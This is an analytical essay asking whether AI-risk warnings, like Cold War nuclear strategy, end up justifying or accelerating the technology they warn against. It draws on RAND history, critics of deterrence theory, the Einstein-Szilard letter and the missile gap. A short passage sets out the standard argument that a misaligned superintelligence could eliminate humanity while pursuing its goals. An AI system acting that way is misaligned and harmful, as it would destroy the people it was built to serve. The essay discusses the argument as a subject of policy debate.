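# Did Nuclear Strategy Justify Weapons While AI Risk Reasoning Urges Restraint?

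## The claim that the two kinds of reasoning point in opposite directions

Nuclear strategy is the theory of how states can threaten, fight or avoid a nuclear war. In the United States, civilians developed much of it from the late 1940s on, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. AI risk reasoning is younger, and consists of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and the policies people draw from those arguments. Writers on AI policy often compare the two technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

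Critics of the nuclear strategists accused them of providing reasons to build weapons. Defenders of AI risk reasoning say this accusation doesn't apply to their side, because most people who fear an AI catastrophe call for caution or a halt. Others reply that the warnings have still sped up AI development.

### The nuclear strategists

Civilian scientists had proved useful in planning American bomber operations during the Second World War, and the generals wanted to keep them. As Prasad and Schneider recount in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Force agreed to the plan for RAND in 1945, and he and General Curtis LeMay found $10 million in unspent war funds to start it. RAND hired mathematicians and physicists, then economists and political scientists, and had some 200 academics by about 1949. The Air Force supplied 95 percent of RAND's outside funding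 at first and still supplied 68 percent in 1959. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought a group of RAND people to the Pentagon.

Research funded by the Air Force did not always reach the conclusions the Air Force wanted. In 1954 a RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter found that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy America's nuclear bombers on the ground, since radar would miss low-flying planes. Wohlstetter's group advised keeping the bombers in the United States and spreading them over several bases. LeMay, who by then commanded the bombers, opposed the advice without success.

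The strategists wanted to secure deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The word comes from criminology. In *Strange Stability*, the historian Benjamin Wilson (2025) dates its arrival in the nuclear debate to September 1951, when Senator Brien McMahon, a former Justice Department lawyer, used it in calling for thousands of atomic weapons. Two years later Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, used it to suggest a limit on their number. Dean thought that if a few thousand bombs already deterred the Soviet Union, hundreds of thousands would deter it little more.

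The size of the force needed for deterrence depends on the difference between a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, and a second strike, the retaliation that surviving forces can still deliver. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that deterrence requires the ability to strike second, which merely owning bombs does not provide. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of those bombers would survive the attack, even if dispersed and sheltered, at about one in a million. A force able to strike back had to meet six requirements: operate affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there and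 destroy its targets.

Strategists wanted what they came to call strategic stability, meaning that neither side would strike first even in a crisis. Wilson explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that their practical advice was to put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines, where the enemy could not destroy them first. Most of the dispute about the strategists arises because they often recommended new weapons as a way to prevent war. Few people doubt that they wanted to prevent it. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, criticizes the field's language but still thinks that the vast majority of people working in it want to reduce nuclear dangers.

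### The people who reason about AI catastrophe

Two terms recur in their writing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. People often use "AGI" more loosely. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, observes that they apply it to anything from an effectively omniscient machine to "chatbots which usually don't hallucinate". As a result, when one person warns about the omniscient machine, another may hear a description of a very good product.

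The argument is that humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals by being more intelligent, and a superintelligence could outcompete humans in the same way. It would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it. Matching those goals to human values, a problem that researchers call alignment, looks very hard, and a superintelligence with other goals would eliminate humanity in the course of reaching them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has pressed this case longest. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the case is less settled than that title suggests. Milder versions have spread widely. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* recounts that in May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement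 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

No single funder supports these people as the Air Force supported RAND. They work at nonprofits, universities and, in some cases, the companies that build the most capable models. Much of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which by Landau-Taylor's count directed about $15 million in 2024 to small organisations working on AI policy. The two groups have ties, though. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million for work on AI governance, and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied risks of human extinction at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

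### The argument in steps, and the reply to it

Laid out in order, the defence of AI risk reasoning runs like this:

1. Critics faulted nuclear strategy for justifying the building of nuclear weapons.
2. AI risk reasoning mostly recommends restraint, that is, slowing, limiting or stopping the development of dangerous AI.
3. So the criticism of nuclear strategy does not transfer to AI risk reasoning.

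The opening premise, that nuclear strategy justified weapons, is a fair account of what critics said, whether or not they were right. Cohn (1987) wrote in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* that the strategists "create the theory that informs and legitimates American nuclear strategic practice".

Even Landau-Taylor, who thinks the movement's strategy has failed badly, grants that its members mostly agree on slowing AI down, though they are split over export controls, treaties and safety benchmarks. This supports the premise that AI risk reasoning urges restraint. But there are prominent exceptions. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* points to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and to a January 2025 newspaper article by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as texts that place hope in the United States building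 AGI before anyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adapts nuclear deterrence to AI, and its bibliography lists *On Thermonuclear War*, by the RAND strategist Herman Kahn. Authors who favour restraint may still outnumber the others by a wide margin, but this matters less if policymakers mainly read the exceptions.

The counter-charge can grant both premises and still reject the conclusion, which follows only if the trouble with nuclear strategy was what the strategists recommended. If the trouble was that more weapons got built, then people who asked for restraint but brought about a build-up are open to much the same complaint. Landau-Taylor argues at length that the people who fear superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful. He expects the same pattern in Washington, where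 a government persuaded that AI decides the future would fund it for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He says he raised this worry with two leaders of the movement in 2013 and both found it entirely plausible.

These claims are not equally strong. The claim about laboratories concerns past events, so documents can provide evidence for or against it, while the claim about Washington was a forecast when he made it. If he remembers the 2013 conversation correctly, it shows that the danger was foreseeable, but not that it came about.

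### Recommendation, use and effect

Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: what the person making an argument recommends, who uses the argument and for what, and what the argument causes compared with what would have happened without it. The defence in steps rests on recommendations, while the counter-charge is about causes, so both can be true.

Officials can use a theory to justify a decision that the theory did not cause. Cohn's article begins by saying that the strategists' theory informs and legitimates nuclear practice, but by the end she suspects that strategic talk is mostly "a gloss" on decisions that officials make for utterly different reasons. If so, officials used the theory constantly but it changed little, because they would have bought the missiles anyway. Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles*, reaches a similar view of many strategic thinkers, who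 at best provided a rationale for policies that politicians had adopted on political grounds. Amadae, in *Deterrence*, holds the opposite, that deterrence theory gave Western military policy its intellectual framework. An intermediate position is that a justification written after the decision can still matter if Congress would have refused the money without it.

The same disagreement applies to AI. Anyone who thinks the strategists' theories had little influence has reason to doubt that a few essays about superintelligence founded an industry. But ideas may matter more in AI, though this has to be argued case by case. The Air Force already had bombers and a budget before RAND wrote anything for it, whereas a new laboratory needs founders who believe in the project and investors who believe the founders.

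An invented example shows how people can accept a warning about a weapon and still build it. A geologist discovers that a clay on the border between two countries can yield an explosive a hundred times stronger than any in use. She publishes the finding with a plea to leave the clay in the ground, since neither country would survive a war fought with it. Both defence ministers believe her report, and each assumes the other has read it too. Within a year both countries are digging up the clay, and both ministers have quoted her description of the danger in their requests for funding.

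The geologist recommended restraint, but the ministers used her work for a build-up. Her effect depends on when somebody else would have found the clay. She brought the digging forward by a few months if a mining company would have announced the find the following spring, or by about twenty years if nobody else would have looked there for that long.

The ministers accept her warning about what the clay can do but reject her advice, and they need not be fools to do so. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) urges cooperation, but it also describes a stark version of their reasoning, in which people who see a conflict as a struggle for survival may rationally prefer a 10 percent risk of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of defeat. A more frightening warning can give such people a stronger reason to develop the technology first.

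### Complaints that a different conclusion would not answer

Some criticisms of the nuclear strategists, including the complaint about their abstract language, applied whether they wanted more weapons or fewer. Cohn spent a year among people who said "collateral damage" for human deaths and "clean bombs" for weapons that release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. She found that the vocabulary affected her thinking even when she was arguing for restraint. She would get excited about a new strategic justification for a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and notice a day or two later that she had stopped thinking about the people who would burn. She thought this could happen to hawks and doves alike. AI risk writers are often blunter (Yudkowsky once proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a name for the field), but this defence against the complaint is separate from their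 support for a pause.

Another complaint was false precision. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, found that Kahn's figures for the dead in a "likely" nuclear attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, with no visible principle behind the choice. Green also thought the theory was untestable. Kahn had written about civil defence in a nuclear war, but he could not have studied either one because neither had ever existed. Payne (2022), in *Deterrence is Not Rocket Science*, reports that later critics made a similar point, saying that everyone in the nuclear debate is an "arm-chair general" because nobody has experience of nuclear warfare.

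Nobody has experience of superintelligence either. Landau-Taylor objects to forecasts of its arrival much as Green objected to Kahn, on the ground that stating a guess as a probability distribution does not supply reasons for it. A poorly supported estimate is equally weak whether it is used to argue for building weapons or for a moratorium on AI. A defender of AI risk reasoning can make the serious argument that ignorance is itself a reason for caution when the worst outcome is extinction. But the strategists had a version of this argument too. Green read Kahn as arguing that since anything might happen in a war, the country must prepare for everything.

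### Seven cases

Whether recommendations and effects went the same way can be settled only by examining particular episodes. Two of the seven cases come from nuclear history. The first pairs the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support atomic research with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, because in both episodes Americans raced a rival who turned out not to be racing. Physicists rather than strategists wrote the letter. The second case is the thinking behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It is included because it challenges the first premise of the argument. If strategists helped to limit weapons, "justifying weapons" is a poor summary of what they did.

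Of the five AI cases, the campaigns to pause or stop AI most favour the defence, because they ask for restraint outright. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, is the best evidence for the counter-charge. The other two cases are writings that discuss AI risk in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China, and developers' warnings about their own models. For each of the seven cases, the questions are what people recommended, who used the argument, what followed, and what would probably have happened without the argument.

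Seven prominent episodes are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often warnings backfire. They are also biased toward cases where warnings did backfire, because a laboratory that somebody founded after reading about superintelligence leaves records, while a decision not to found one for the same reason leaves almost none.

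## What critics meant when they said strategy justified weapons

The claim that nuclear strategy "justified" weapons can mean three things. It can mean that strategists gave reasons for building a weapon, for example that the enemy could destroy the existing bombers on the ground. It can mean that they calculated how many weapons to buy. It can also mean that they made planning for nuclear war look normal and respectable, which political scientists call legitimation. Strategists could have this effect even if no government ever bought a missile because of them.

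Critics in the 1960s made all three accusations, sometimes in the same essay, but the accusations need different evidence. Anyone who says that an argument supplied a reason or a number should be able to name a decision it influenced. Legitimation is harder to test because it affects what officials and voters will accept, which people seldom record.

### A reason to build

Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate, had helped to develop operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the Second World War. RAND's methods grew out of the same work, so he was attacking something he understood. His "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" appeared in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. The argument he objected to runs roughly like this:

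1. Soviet leaders might rationally choose to attack if they expected little retaliation.
2. A surprise attack could destroy almost all of America's nuclear forces before they got off the ground.
3. So the United States needs new forces that can survive such an attack, however many weapons it already has.

Blackett did not believe an attack could succeed so completely. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962) quotes his complaint that Wohlstetter, Klaus Knorr, Oskar Morgenstern and Bernard Brodie had offered "no convincing evidence" that Russia could manage a "near 100 per cent effective first strike".

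The figure has to be that high because hydrogen bombs are so destructive. If the United States had 1,000 bombers, an attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave ten, which could destroy ten cities. Wohlstetter answered that surviving the attack is only one of several hurdles. If half of the surviving bombers never get their orders, half of the rest fail to reach enemy territory, and half of those that reach it fail to get through the defences, about one of the ten is left. These numbers are invented, but the real dispute depended on similar numbers, and neither man could check them without a war.

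Blackett's view pointed towards a smaller force. Wohlstetter had already quoted him asking how little effort deterrence required. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) sided with Blackett and agreed that the main danger came from frightened or mad people rather than calculating ones. But it said he should have given more weight to Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile, since the Russians could not know how many would come at them out of the sea. Polaris was the kind of hidden second-strike weapon that the strategists favoured, so a reader could share Blackett's confidence in the nuclear balance partly because of a weapon that Wohlstetter's reasoning supported.

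Wohlstetter's readers also read claims into his argument that he had not made. Air Force magazine, introducing his article, said that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal". It did repeat his point that the force had to survive a first strike. But a force can do that without being overwhelming, and a very large force parked on open runways is still vulnerable to attack.

Philip Green, a political scientist, found a more alarming example of method leading to weapons in Herman Kahn's work. By Green's account, Kahn wanted to show that deterrence could include an American ability to strike first. To do that, he had to show that the country could survive the resulting war, and he relied on a RAND study of civil defence. The study concluded that the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or the likely casualties if each occurred alone. Kahn admitted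 that it had not examined how these effects would interact, and that one "cannot help but have some doubts" about all of them happening together. A nuclear war would cause all of them at once, so this omission left a very large gap in the case for first-strike forces.

Green also thought that acquiring such forces was irrational in the long run, because the Soviet Union's logical next step would be a new weapon that endangered America's retaliatory force again. Strategists would then write about that new vulnerability.

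The mathematician Anatol Rapoport, another critic, was interested in the same spiral. In a lecture in Japan, Rapoport (1978), in *Three Modes of Conflict*, explained it with a model by Lewis Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist. A country in this model adds arms faster when its rival has many, and more slowly when it already has many itself. With x and y as the two countries' levels of armament, the equations are usually written:

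dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, a and b measure how much the burden of its existing arms restrains it, and g and h represent standing hostility. If kl is smaller than ab, the two countries' arms levels stabilize, though possibly at a high level. If kl is larger, they either keep rising or fall to disarmament, depending on where they start. Richardson applied the model to the military budgets of the main European powers from 1908 to 1914 and found an unstable system. Combined budgets only £5 million lower would have sent it towards disarmament.

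Rapoport warned against taking this conclusion entirely seriously, since the model leaves out nearly everything. He did take the mechanism seriously. Both superpowers justified their new weapons by "national security", and both felt less secure as the weapons accumulated. The equations don't include strategists, but strategists would affect k, which measures how strongly a government reacts to its rival's weapons. Persuading a government that deterrence is delicate would raise k, while persuading it that a few surviving bombers are enough would lower it.

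### A number to buy

The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) published an account of how planners could arrive at the size of a deterrent force. They start from the losses that the enemy would find unacceptable, assume the worst about how many of their own weapons would survive an attack, and add a safety factor. As a formula, the number of weapons needed is:

N = (D × f) / (s × p)

D is the number of weapons that must reach their targets, s is the share of the arsenal that survives the enemy's attack, p is the share of surviving weapons that work and get through, and f is the safety factor.

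Suppose that 100 weapons must reach their targets. If half survive and half of those get through, the country needs 400. If only a tenth survive, it needs 2,000, and a safety factor of 1.5 raises this to 3,000. The enemy and the targets are the same in each case, so the larger force comes entirely from a more pessimistic estimate of survival and the added safety factor. Before a war, nobody can show that the estimate is wrong. Green's complaint that one can prove anything with the right numbers applies well to such calculations.

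But the formula doesn't always produce a large number of weapons. Optimistic assumptions give a small one, and Gordon Dean had used the idea of deterrence to suggest a ceiling. Opponents of the build-up also made their own calculations. Seymour Melman, an American professor of industrial engineering, argued that the United States had far more weapons than it needed to destroy the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Myth of Overkill*, written by an analyst with ties to RAND, mocked him as "the prophet of overkill".

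Defenders of the field are fairly comfortable with this part of the accusation. Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive*, asked who could rationally say whether the defence budget should be higher or lower, or what it should buy, without expertise on military forces. He has a point, because somebody will choose a number anyway. Whether the strategists' numbers did harm depends on what the generals would have asked for without them.

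### Making nuclear war respectable

Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) is mainly about the legitimation of war. A 1970 New York Review of Books essay on his work quotes him as saying that the strategists were deliberately trying to rehabilitate war "as a normal event among civilized nations". He thought that game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, owed much of its popularity to this effort. In his view, people admired whatever looked realistic and tough-minded, and equations gave that impression. He did not oppose the mathematics itself, which he taught and wrote textbooks about.

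Game theory can handle a conflict only after someone has reduced it to a game with fixed rules and put a value on every outcome. He argued that the strategists went wrong at this step by choosing the wrong game. They treated the Cold War as zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other, so the two sides have nothing to cooperate about. If the Cold War were like that, any weapon that worried the Soviet Union would be worth having.

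This description is unfair to the leading strategists. Green, who disliked their work as much as Rapoport did, reported that they all agreed war was not zero-sum, because both sides can lose. He also reported their claim that game theory shows America is better off if the Soviet Union has an invulnerable retaliatory force. That claim would be absurd in a zero-sum game. Wohlstetter wrote in RAND's *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* that governments' aims are "only partially incompatible".

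Rapoport's work on another game, the prisoner's dilemma, supports a stronger objection, that a strategist who advises only one country can reason correctly at every step and still contribute to a result that nobody wants. Suppose two countries can each arm or refrain. If both refrain, each scores 3, and if both arm, each scores 2. A country that arms alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Arming is worth one point more whatever the other country does, so two governments that each calculate correctly will both arm, and both will be worse off than if neither had.

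Real players often do better than this. Rapoport had pairs of students play such a game for money 300 times in a row, and by the end more than half of the male pairs had settled into steady cooperation. The implications for governments are unclear, because students playing for small sums lose little if a few rounds go badly while they learn to trust each other.

Green raised that difficulty about the experiments of Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to apply game theory to nuclear bargaining. In one of them, two people who could not communicate each had to divide $100 between themselves and the other. They got the money only if their divisions matched, and most chose 50–50. Schelling concluded that hostile powers might also settle on obvious stopping points without talking, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Green replied that the volunteers shared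 a culture, faced no real threats and had little at stake. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch provoked some real hostility among volunteers in similar experiments, the results pointed against Schelling's conclusion.

Green thought the weakness of the science mattered because of how people used it. In his view, Schelling's later writing on arms control had come to present deterrence as the best policy and showed only disdain for general disarmament. Other theorists proved that deterrence was rational by assuming that the nation valued only the things deterrence protects. Their analyses were therefore ways of "logically describing—but not of validating" policies they already supported. Because the public took these theorists for experts, people who opposed the policies looked ignorant or biased.

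Green's essay also discusses the political scientist J. David Singer, who used the strategists' own vocabulary to argue for nuclear disarmament. Green thought Singer made a better case against reasonable disarmament proposals than for them. If Green was right, the method favoured weapons even when the person using it wanted fewer of them, and a different recommendation might not have answered the critics. But one unsuccessful book is weak evidence, and other strategists used similar reasoning more successfully to argue for arms control.

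### The replies

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, defended the strategists in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He divided the criticism into doubts about the strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and their integrity. He considered some of it important and some too scurrilous to deserve a reply.

The most basic defence of nuclear strategy is that nuclear weapons exist, so someone has to think about them. The historian Michael Howard described the classical strategists as people who assume that force is part of international relations, that it can and must be "intelligently controlled", and that nobody can eliminate it completely. On this view, a country that stops studying nuclear war still has its missiles, but leaves the plans for using them to people who have thought about it less.

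This is a good answer to anyone who blames the strategists merely for taking an interest in nuclear war, but it is less helpful against the other complaints. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) points out that nearly every student of international relations would accept Howard's description, so it can't settle how many weapons a country should have, or whether it should have any. Green objected that strategists such as Kahn had dismissed disarmament without studying it.

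Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist, challenged Rapoport directly in a 1965 review of *Strategy and Conscience* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Rapoport replied in the same issue with *The Sources of Anguish*. Brennan had edited the collection of essays that became known as the "bible" of arms control, which made it hard to argue that strategists only wanted more weapons. But his career doesn't answer the complaint that strategy made nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Arms control accepts that the superpowers will keep nuclear forces and tries to make them safer, and to a supporter of disarmament that can look like another way of making those forces respectable.

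Green expanded his case into a book, *Deadly Logic* (1966). The argument was still going on seven years later, when *Strategic thinking and its moral implications* (Kaplan, 1973) included an essay by Green and a reply by Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense. Wolfowitz called his reply "The pot and the kettle", which suggests he thought Green had the same faults he criticized in others.

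### Reasons that came after the decision

Most of these critics assumed that governments listened to strategists. Bruce Kuklick's *Blind Oracles*, a history of the scholars who advised on national security from 1945 to 1976, casts doubt on this. Robert Heineman, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, reports that RAND's economists argued for more military spending and especially more support for the Air Force, which provided most of their funding. But President Eisenhower had little use for their ideas and wanted to cut defence spending. By Kuklick's account, RAND's influence waned between 1946 and 1961, yet the American arsenal grew enormously in those years.

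McNamara received the strategists much better after 1961, but Kuklick finds that they often explained decisions instead of guiding them. After the Cuban missile crisis, scholars from Harvard and RAND hurried to present the outcome as a product of rational analysis. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Kuklick estimates that during the Vietnam War each new theory lasted about a year before another replaced it.

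If Kuklick is right, the charge that strategists supplied the reason for buying weapons, or the number to buy, loses most of its force, but the charge that they legitimated those decisions gets stronger. A theory that arrives after a decision can't have helped anyone make it, so its main use is to make the decision look well considered. The theory may still influence later decisions if it persuades voters to accept more missiles. How far strategists justified weapons purchases after the fact is uncertain, because the clearest examples in Heineman's account of Kuklick's book concern a crisis and a war.

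The defence of AI risk reasoning is stronger against some of these charges than others. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development gives nobody a direct reason to build AI and does not recommend a number of systems, and in those two respects differs from the strategists. But the campaigner's warnings can still help to legitimate AI development if they persuade people that it is a grave task for responsible experts rather than something everyone should leave alone.

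### Who pays, and who writes the history

Lawrence Freedman's *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, first published in 1981 and rewritten with Jeffrey Michaels in 2019, is the standard history. Egeland and colleagues admire its range but think it treats the strategists too much as disinterested scholars. The book describes RAND as an independent non-profit corporation without mentioning its lasting dependence on Air Force money. It says strategists "identified" the axioms of the nuclear age, such as the need for a force that can retaliate, where a sceptic would say they proposed them. It leaves out Cohn's article and Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known scholars of international relations and a severe critic of nuclear strategy.

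Egeland and colleagues suspect that strategists were competing in "a marketplace of justifications", where powerful buyers helped to decide which ideas succeeded and the best arguments did not necessarily win. They give several examples. Pierre Gallois, who argued that France needed its own nuclear weapons, became marketing director of Dassault, the main contractor for France's first nuclear bombers, in 1957. The Martin-Marietta Corporation, then the leading maker of American intercontinental missiles, helped to fund two of Kahn's books, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* and *On Escalation*.

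They don't accuse these men of dishonesty, and the payments alone wouldn't prove it. Kahn had published *On Thermonuclear War* before either of those books, so the company may have paid a man who already held views it liked. That is still a way to influence a debate, because authors with less convenient opinions have to find money elsewhere, and some won't find it.

In *No such thing as a free donation*, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas looked for the same influence in recent research by examining the funding of 45 of the world's leading foreign policy think tanks, mostly around 2018. All 45 took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Such companies funded 58 percent of the think tanks, and such governments funded 91 percent. The government category is broad because it includes every NATO member, so a grant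 from the Norwegian foreign ministry counts.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers about the effects of funding. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. One former researcher said a think tank had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. A manager at a defence company said the company gave money partly in the hope that recipients would hesitate to contradict its interests. But Egeland and Pelopidas consider direct pressure fairly rare, and think funders have the most influence by deciding who gets to write at all.

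The study covers thirteen people who were not chosen as a representative sample, so it can show that these things happen but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas present it as making the influence of funding plausible, not as proving it. They have also taken a side in practice, since the programme Pelopidas directs refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, as they mention in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. Money spent in 2018 is only indirect evidence about the strategists of the 1950s. RAND's own accounts are better evidence, but they are mixed, because the Air Force paid for Wohlstetter's bomber study and LeMay hated the result.

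## The 1939 atomic letter and the missile gap: racing rivals who were not racing

In 1939, and again in the late 1950s, Americans who dreaded a weapon helped build it because they feared a dictatorship would get it first. Both times they misjudged the rival. Germany decided in 1942 not to try to build an atomic bomb. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles ready to fire, although American intelligence agencies had expected at least 140.

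The 1939 letter to President Roosevelt is relevant to the counter-charge that people who fear a technology can speed it up. It isn't evidence for or against the nuclear strategists, because Leo Szilard, the physicist behind it, was not one of them. The missile gap does involve the strategists.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms, a mass of the right material can give off an enormous amount of energy. He kept the idea secret for six years. After German scientists split the uranium atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he and two fellow Hungarian refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt.

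In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) asked Roosevelt for surprisingly little. He thought it almost certain that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in uranium, but called bombs "conceivable—though much less certain". He imagined one that could destroy a port if a boat carried it there, but doubted that an aircraft could lift it. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep government departments informed, secure uranium ore and find money for university experiments, partly from private donors. He did not propose a programme to build a bomb. He mentioned Germany only at the end, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments.

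War broke out in Europe before Einstein's two-page letter about uranium reached Roosevelt in mid-October 1939. The president ordered his officials to act, but he did not approve a full atomic programme until 9 October 1941, after a British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, took 0.4 percent of American national income in its peak year. The letter probably led government research to start earlier, but the two-year delay and the British work make it much harder to credit the letter with everything that followed.

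The fear behind the letter was reasonable in 1939. German physicists were studying uranium, and Germany did not decide against a bomb programme until June 1942, eight months after Roosevelt had approved an American one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans didn't know that they no longer had a rival.

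Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. The others stayed, even after it was fairly clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Many of them had joined to deter Hitler, but the United States used the bombs they built against Japan.

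Szilard had misgivings much earlier. After the first chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, he told his colleague Enrico Fermi that it would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind". In July 1945 he organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and that President Truman make the decision himself. The signers warned that rival powers with such weapons would put cities everywhere in danger of sudden destruction. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman. Szilard opposed nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) records that Einstein came to call his letter "the greatest mistake" he had made.

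The government listened to Szilard's requests for faster research but ignored his calls for restraint. This only partly supports the counter-charge, because in 1939 he was asking for more work on uranium. He was more like someone who fears AI and therefore wants a trusted country to develop it first than like a campaigner for a pause.

### From bomber bases to the Gaither Report

The missile gap grew out of an earlier worry about bombers. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, had 32 bases across Europe and Asia when Wohlstetter's group at RAND studied it. The group advised bringing the bombers home. LeMay, who led the command, fought this partly because he would have had to share control of them with the rest of the Air Force. Prasad and Schneider recount that Wohlstetter bypassed him and went to Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, and General Nathan Twining,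 who accepted the advice in full. The group also proposed that bombers turn back unless they received a further order to attack, so that a false alarm could not start a war.

Neither proposal required more bombers. A second study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), also dealt with protection. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a warhead between continents in about half an hour. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Bombers on the ground now had to survive an attack that would come with almost no warning.

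A panel of civilian experts, known as the Gaither Committee after its first chairman, reported to President Eisenhower on 7 November 1957. Kahn had been a consultant to it. The panel warned that American bombers were vulnerable and urged a larger missile force and shelters for the population. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published the secret text in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. At a congressional hearing that year, a speaker for the committee said that the report had "invented the first missile gap".

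CIA historians Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, date the controversy to December 1957, when the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. The agencies had just watched a missile test and two satellite launches, which were enough to alarm them without the panel, so "invented" overstates the panel's role.

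Wohlstetter finished "The Delicate Balance of Terror" a year later. An essay in the collection *Strategy and Nuclear Deterrence*, quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, traces the article to his frustration with the Air Force. Since Sputnik, the United States had tried to match Soviet rockets with more of its own. Wohlstetter thought the country had misunderstood the problem, because it could have as many missiles as its enemy and still lose them all in the first hour of a war. He was especially doubtful about Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles that Washington was sending to Europe, where an enormous Soviet attack could easily reach them.

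He also gave an economic argument against relying on larger numbers of bombers. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a Soviet missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favour. So a country that bought more unprotected bombers would run out of money before it was safe. He wanted forces that were harder to destroy, and thought they would also make arms limits easier to agree, since a country that cheated would have to hide far more weapons to gain an advantage.

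Yet some of Wohlstetter's calculations could make almost any arsenal look small. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons would destroy half the population of a city of 900,000 people without shelters. Against strong shelters, the attacker would need about 60, and against deep rock shelters, more than a thousand. A planner who took the last figure seriously would order a great many missiles. Wohlstetter also warned that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. An Air Force officer could quote that warning in a budget request and leave out the reasoning about protection.

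### Counting missiles that nobody could find

In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his country had organised mass production of intercontinental missiles. He was bluffing, but CIA analysts believed him. The bluff worked well because Americans could see so little of the Soviet Union. They could observe test launches, but their U-2 spy planes had yet to photograph large areas of the country.

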